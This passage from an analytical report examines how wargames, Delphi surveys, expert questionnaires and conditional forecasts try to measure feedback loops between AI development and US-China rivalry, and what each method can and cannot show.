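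Three people facilitated these games and helped design them. For the study, each listed their answers to three questions, one of which was about recurring storylines and strategies. A co-author who had not run any of the games, Alexander Saeri, then led a session in which they grouped the answers into clusters. The patterns they reported include effects in both directions:

| What happens in the game | Direction | How often |
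|---|---|---|
| The side that is behind attacks to stop the leader from completing the most advanced AI | AI to rivalry | "Quite a few" games |
| China invades Taiwan, mainly to control its chip factories | AI to rivalry | About a third of the most recent games |
| Losing Taiwanese chips slows American AI but does not stop it | Rivalry to AI | Usual result of an invasion or blockade |
| Governments race through their companies, with funding, contracts or partnerships | Rivalry to AI | Most games |
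| Someone secretly breaks an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly | Rivalry to AI | Usual result in the few games with an agreement |

All the teams also try to hoard researchers, data and computing power. In the Taiwan games, competition for chips leads to an invasion. The invasion slows AI in the United States, which is a balancing effect, but it also worsens relations, which may be a reinforcing one. China can gain computing power if it gets the chip factories running again.

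This evidence is narrower than the number of games suggests. Hundreds of people played, but the findings come from the memories of three people, who also co-wrote the paper. They had filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. They regularly exchanged lessons while the games were going on, so Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that their three sets of reflections are not independent.

Some of the patterns also follow from the game's rules. The designers set up the game so that companies outpace governments unless governments act early, and then report that government policy is slow and reactive. New AI products create ready-made "concerns", which lower a global stability score unless players deal with them. The score typically starts at 7 out of 10 and falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, which reflects how the designers expected AI to affect the world as much as how the players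 behaved.

Choices that the rules left open are more informative. No team delayed the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that option in almost every game and many players cared about AI safety. But the game was about to end, so a team that waited had little chance to benefit.

Players representing the Chinese government and a Chinese company often acted as one team without being asked to. They also tended to take safety at least as seriously as the American government's players did. But none of the in-person games took place in China (21 of the 43 were in Britain), so these patterns may mainly reflect how Western players imagine Chinese officials.

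A different kind of game could measure a link directly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention "alternative conditions" games, which compare decisions under different circumstances. If a facilitator imposed a blockade of Taiwan in 20 randomly chosen games and not in 20 others, the difference in later AI spending would show how the blockade affected players' spending. Intelligence Rising was mainly meant for teaching, and its organisers did not run it this way.

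### Rating 24 risks

Saeri also led a much larger study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

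Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming no extra safeguards and once assuming that organisations and governments take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures.

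Two of the risks are closely related to geopolitical competition:

| Risk | Experts in this area | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no extra safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (95% interval 12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race in which AI developers or "state-like actors" release unsafe systems to gain an advantage. "Power centralisation" means that AI concentrates power and resources in certain groups, such as the owners of the most powerful systems.

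Safeguards reduce the estimated risk from competition by more than half, but the scenario does not specify whether every country adopts them. An expert who imagined both the United States and China taking precautions had assumed that much of the problem was solved. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, similarly notes that if one country regulates dangerous AI, the world may still be at risk from countries that do not.

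A single rating for "competitive dynamics" covers both companies and states, so it also hides differences in how experts see the two. One expert thought AI companies could easily calm their race, for example by setting up a shared insurer that polices its members, but was less certain about competition between states.

The results and methods sections do not give averages for each round, so the evidence of how opinions changed comes from the experts' comments. One expert revised their ratings for competition after reading other people's reasons and concluding that some quite severe harms could be traced back to it. The same expert added, "Competitive pressures might also exacerbate geopolitical tensions, or vice versa." The words "or vice versa" suggest a loop, but the questionnaire had no question where experts could record one.

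### Why separate ratings reveal little about links

The first rating is based on the assumption that competition leads to unsafe AI, and the second on the assumption that AI leads to concentrated power. Neither measures whether concentrated power would intensify the competition.

We cannot settle this from the percentages either. If the chance of catastrophe is 16.6% from competition and 18.0% from concentrated power, the chance of both could be anywhere from zero to 16.6%, and would be about 3% if the two were unrelated. So if concentrated power did cause a catastrophe, the chance that competition also caused one could be anywhere from 0% to 92%. Even the exact chance of both would not show which risk affected the other, or whether a third factor, such as faster AI progress, affected both.

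The same problem affects the study's headline result, that 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If these catastrophes were independent, the chance of at least one would be at least 85%. If they nearly always occurred together, it could be as low as 21.5%, the probability for the most dangerous single risk. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess this combined probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated.

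Asking different people about each direction creates a similar gap. Suppose 60% of a panel of AI researchers believe that AI progress increases rivalry, and 60% of a panel of diplomats believe that rivalry speeds up AI. Even if the two panels had identical views, the share who believed both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. To find out how many believe in a loop, a survey would have to ask the same people about both directions.

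### A survey that asks about both directions

*AI and the Next Global Order*, a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, asks the same experts about both AI development and geopolitical competition. It first asks them to place the world of 2035 on two scales. One is for how many actors can build the most advanced AI, from a few to dozens, and the other runs from common international rules to fully fragmented ones.

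It then asks how much each of seven events would shift those estimates if it happened within three years. The events include a military conflict or acute crisis between the United States and China, a binding international AI treaty, and a government takeover of a leading AI company. These questions cover the influence of geopolitics on AI.

Other survey questions cover the opposite direction, from AI to geopolitics. One is whether the current course of AI development makes relations between the United States and China more or less stable over the next decade. Another is whether using AI in military systems makes war between great powers more likely by 2035.

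The answers could show what kind of loop a respondent has in mind. The survey describes four futures, one for each combination of concentrated or widespread AI capability and common or fragmented rules. Respondents rank them from most stabilising to most destabilising, based on the likelihood of great-power conflict and other crises. Suppose a respondent thinks a crisis between the United States and China would fragment the rules, and ranks the futures with fragmented rules as the most destabilising. Together, those answers describe a reinforcing loop, in which a crisis fragments the rules and so makes the next crisis more likely.

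However, the strength of the loop can't be measured from these answers, because a ranking does not show how much more likely conflict becomes. The scales also leave out the speed and safety of AI development. A war that set back every country's AI by five years might not change the number of countries at the frontier, so a respondent could correctly answer that it would have little effect on the first scale. CFR tells respondents that it will publish the answers in aggregate, but for studying the loop it would be more useful to publish how each person's answers relate to one another.

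Other projects cover both AI and rivalry without asking how one affects the other. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* reports on a survey of geopolitical strategists about war and technology. According to Semafor, 70% of the roughly 450 respondents expect a conflict over Taiwan within a decade, up from 65% a year earlier. The 70% figure is the share of respondents who expect a conflict, not the probability of one. If every respondent thought the chance was 55%, all of them could say they expected it.

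Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) describes an early attempt to study AI and geopolitics together. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University wrote three scenarios that linked the future of the AI industry to US-China tensions, and used crowd forecasting to study them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) covers a later project with the forecasting platform Metaculus on AI in nuclear forces and US-China tensions. Forecasts of two trends can show that both are likely to rise, but forecasters need a separate question to estimate the link between them.

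More often, researchers ask only how technology affects security. In *Forecasting the Future Impact of Emerging Technologies on International Stability and Human Security*, 30 experts forecast how twelve technologies would develop in the United States, Russia and China up to 2040 and scored their possible effects. OpenAI published a paper in February 2026 that draws on interviews with former US defence secretaries and national security advisers. Laird (2026), in *AI and International Security*, summarises it as being about how AI could change the foundations of national power. BASIC's *Mapping the Influence* (2024) rates how influential each technology is, placing lethal autonomous weapons at "very influential" and military decision-support AI one step lower. It also identifies feedback loops between weapons, perceptions and security interests as an obstacle to designing arms control, but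 rating each technology separately cannot capture these loops.

### Forecasts with conditions attached

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, so it comes closer to describing a link between the two. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has made many of these forecasts, is a group of 339 experts who make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

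The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The median expert put this chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if it is rapid.

The fivefold increase may partly reflect the dangers of a race between the United States and China, rather than the effect of faster AI alone. The question does not specify why progress was rapid, and a forecaster may reasonably suppose that it would be fastest if the two countries were racing. Asking about four futures, with slow or rapid progress and with or without an effective treaty, would help separate the effect of racing from that of faster AI.

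The median expert in the same survey gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive did not count towards the forecast because the models were already public. The forecast's precise wording makes it easy to check but excludes one of the clearest ways a government can limit who benefits from AI.

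*Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* is a conditional question on a play-money prediction market. Its author wanted to know whether the damage to the chip supply would outweigh the boost from military research. The question is well chosen because experts could agree on both effects and still disagree about the total. However, if no war happens, the question is void and nobody learns who was right. If one does happen, nobody can observe how AI would have developed without it.

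### Putting the question to one expert

To study a loop, a survey needs to ask each expert about both directions, with dates to avoid contradictions like those in the MTAIR example. For the chip controls, the questions and one expert's invented answers could be:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| If the US tightens its limits on chip rental by Chinese firms in 2027, how likely are Chinese models to be more than nine months behind at the end of 2028? | 60% |
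| If it does not? | 40% |
| If they are more than nine months behind at the end of 2028, how likely is the US to tighten the limits in 2029? | 30% |
| If they are not? | 50% |

If the US tightens the limits in 2027, the chance that it does so again in 2029 is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 38%. If it does not, the chance is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 42%. By this expert's estimates, tightening in 2027 therefore makes tightening in 2029 slightly less likely, which is a weak balancing loop. The difference of 4 percentage points is the product of the two effects, which are 20 points each (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04).

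This calculation covers only the route through the gap between American and Chinese models. As a check, the survey could include a direct question about how the 2027 decision would affect the 2029 decision. If the same expert answered 60% with tightening and 40% without, the total effect would be a 20-point rise. Something other than the gap would have to explain that rise, and a likely candidate is evasion, which led to the November 2026 rule.

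The questions should also give the reason the US tightened its limits, for example that Congress added them to an unrelated budget bill at the last minute. Otherwise, an expert might assume that the US was reacting to a Chinese breakthrough and expect a smaller gap.

Alternatively, each expert could draw a causal map. Everyone would get the same short list of factors, such as each country's AI capability, its fear of the other and its spending on chips. They would draw arrows between the factors and give each one a sign, a rough strength and a delay. MTAIR's plan to check that experts understand terms the same way would be a useful first step.

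Researchers should look for loops in each expert's map before averaging the maps, since averaging can create or hide loops. If 70 of 100 experts drew a loop between AI capability and fear, that would be evidence of a common belief. The delays would matter too, because experts who agreed on every arrow might still disagree about whether a government takes two months or five years to respond.

Maps are better for finding out which links experts consider important, and conditional forecasts are better for measuring a few of them. A survey could start with maps and then ask for forecasts about the links that appear most often. The order of the questions may influence the answers, so half of the experts should start with the effect of AI on rivalry and half with the effect of rivalry on AI.

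### Shared stories and missing track records

Experts may agree only because they share an assumption. The blog post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that most AI forecasts assume a conflict over Taiwan would largely be about AI. Its author thinks there is a decent chance that a war would start before either government took artificial general intelligence seriously. Such a war could still cut off the supply of chips, but AI would not have caused it. A panel that assumed AI was the cause would mistake this one-way influence for a loop.

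Intelligence Rising is vulnerable to this objection. Its organisers recruited groups by word of mouth, mostly among people already interested in AI strategy and risk. All five conference games were held at meetings of the effective altruism community, which is unusually concerned about AI. In the MIT study, 79% of the experts were from North America or Europe, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

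The experts and the modellers also overlap. Many of the MIT study's authors took part as experts, and the author list includes David Manheim, Malcolm Murray and Ze Shen Chin, who all helped build models of AI risk described earlier. If the panel agrees with those models, that is weaker confirmation than agreement from people who had never seen them.

The Delphi method's anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with famous colleagues, but it cannot remove assumptions that all the participants share. Recruiting more Chinese officials, chip engineers and historians of war would help more than adding another hundred AI risk specialists. Researchers could also report the reasons behind each answer, which would at least show when all the participants relied on the same one.

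Question wording can mislead even the people who run a survey. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after readers found an error in how it had presented a question about AI scenarios, according to the discussion below the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The question involved predicting other people's judgements, which is easily confused with predicting what will happen.

The lack of a track record is harder to fix. In 2022 and 2023, Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing political forecasts, and three co-authors analysed predictions from 1988 and 1997 for *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. A government deciding on AI policy cannot wait decades to find out which experts to trust.

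A good forecasting record in one field may not carry over to another. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may be less well calibrated than proven forecasters, who usually give lower probabilities of extreme outcomes. But Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a secondary summary, reports that in an earlier tournament such forecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7% to AI advances that later happened. Specialists came closer, at 24.6%, but also underestimated AI progress. It is therefore unclear which group to trust about a loop that involves both technology and politics.

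Asking experts to forecast smaller, more frequent events would build a track record faster. US chip rules changed several times in 2026, and companies publish their investment every quarter. An expert who repeatedly predicted how new rules would affect Chinese chip orders could have a meaningful score within two or three years. The score would test how well they understand the peacetime links between AI development and geopolitical competition, though it would not prove that they could predict a war.

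### Describing ignorance

Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that asking for a single probability is often the wrong approach. Probabilities work well for randomness, such as which side of a die will come up, but the main problem with AI risk is ignorance, which is more like not knowing what is printed on the sides.

Suppose someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Going by those sides, the probability of rolling a star is one in three. But only one of the six sides is certain to have a star, which gives a probability of at least one-sixth. Lohn calls this the Belief. Up to four sides could have a star, so the probability could be as high as four-sixths, which is the Plausibility. The gap between the two represents ignorance.

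Lohn suggests recording an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that something will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is 1 minus the second. Suppose two experts assess a catastrophe as [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. Both triplets correspond to a probability of 25%, because certainty that it will happen is a quarter of the total certainty in each. But the first expert has strong evidence against a catastrophe, while the second has almost no evidence either way.

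This distinction is useful for the weakest link in the chip loop, the influence of Chinese chip progress on US policy. An expert might assign a triplet of [0.2, 0.1, 0.7] (invented numbers) to the claim that such progress led the US to ease its H200 rules. As a single probability, this would be 67%, which sounds fairly confident. The wide gap between the triplet's Belief of 0.2 and Plausibility of 0.9 shows that the evidence is thin. That is a reason to look for better evidence, such as internal government documents, before putting the link into a model.

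The approach becomes less informative when links are combined. If two independent links each have a Belief of 0.2 and a Plausibility of 0.9, the claim that both exist has a Belief of 0.04 and a Plausibility of 0.81. A range this wide may accurately reflect what is known, but it gives a government little help in choosing between a treaty and another round of export controls.

Analysts can also adjust triplets for an expert's reliability. In one of Lohn's examples, an analyst who considers an expert 30% reliable changes [0.2, 0.8, 0] to [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. If the expert has no track record, the 30% is a guess, so the adjustment moves the subjective judgement from the expert to the analyst.

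Ignorance is also difficult to score, because an expert who answers [0, 0, 1] to every question will never be wrong. Dated probabilities are therefore better for events that happen often, such as changes to chip rules, because experts can learn from their mistakes. For a war over Taiwan or a treaty on superintelligence, which offer few such lessons, a survey could ask for a probability and add Lohn's two questions about the strength of the evidence for and against the outcome.
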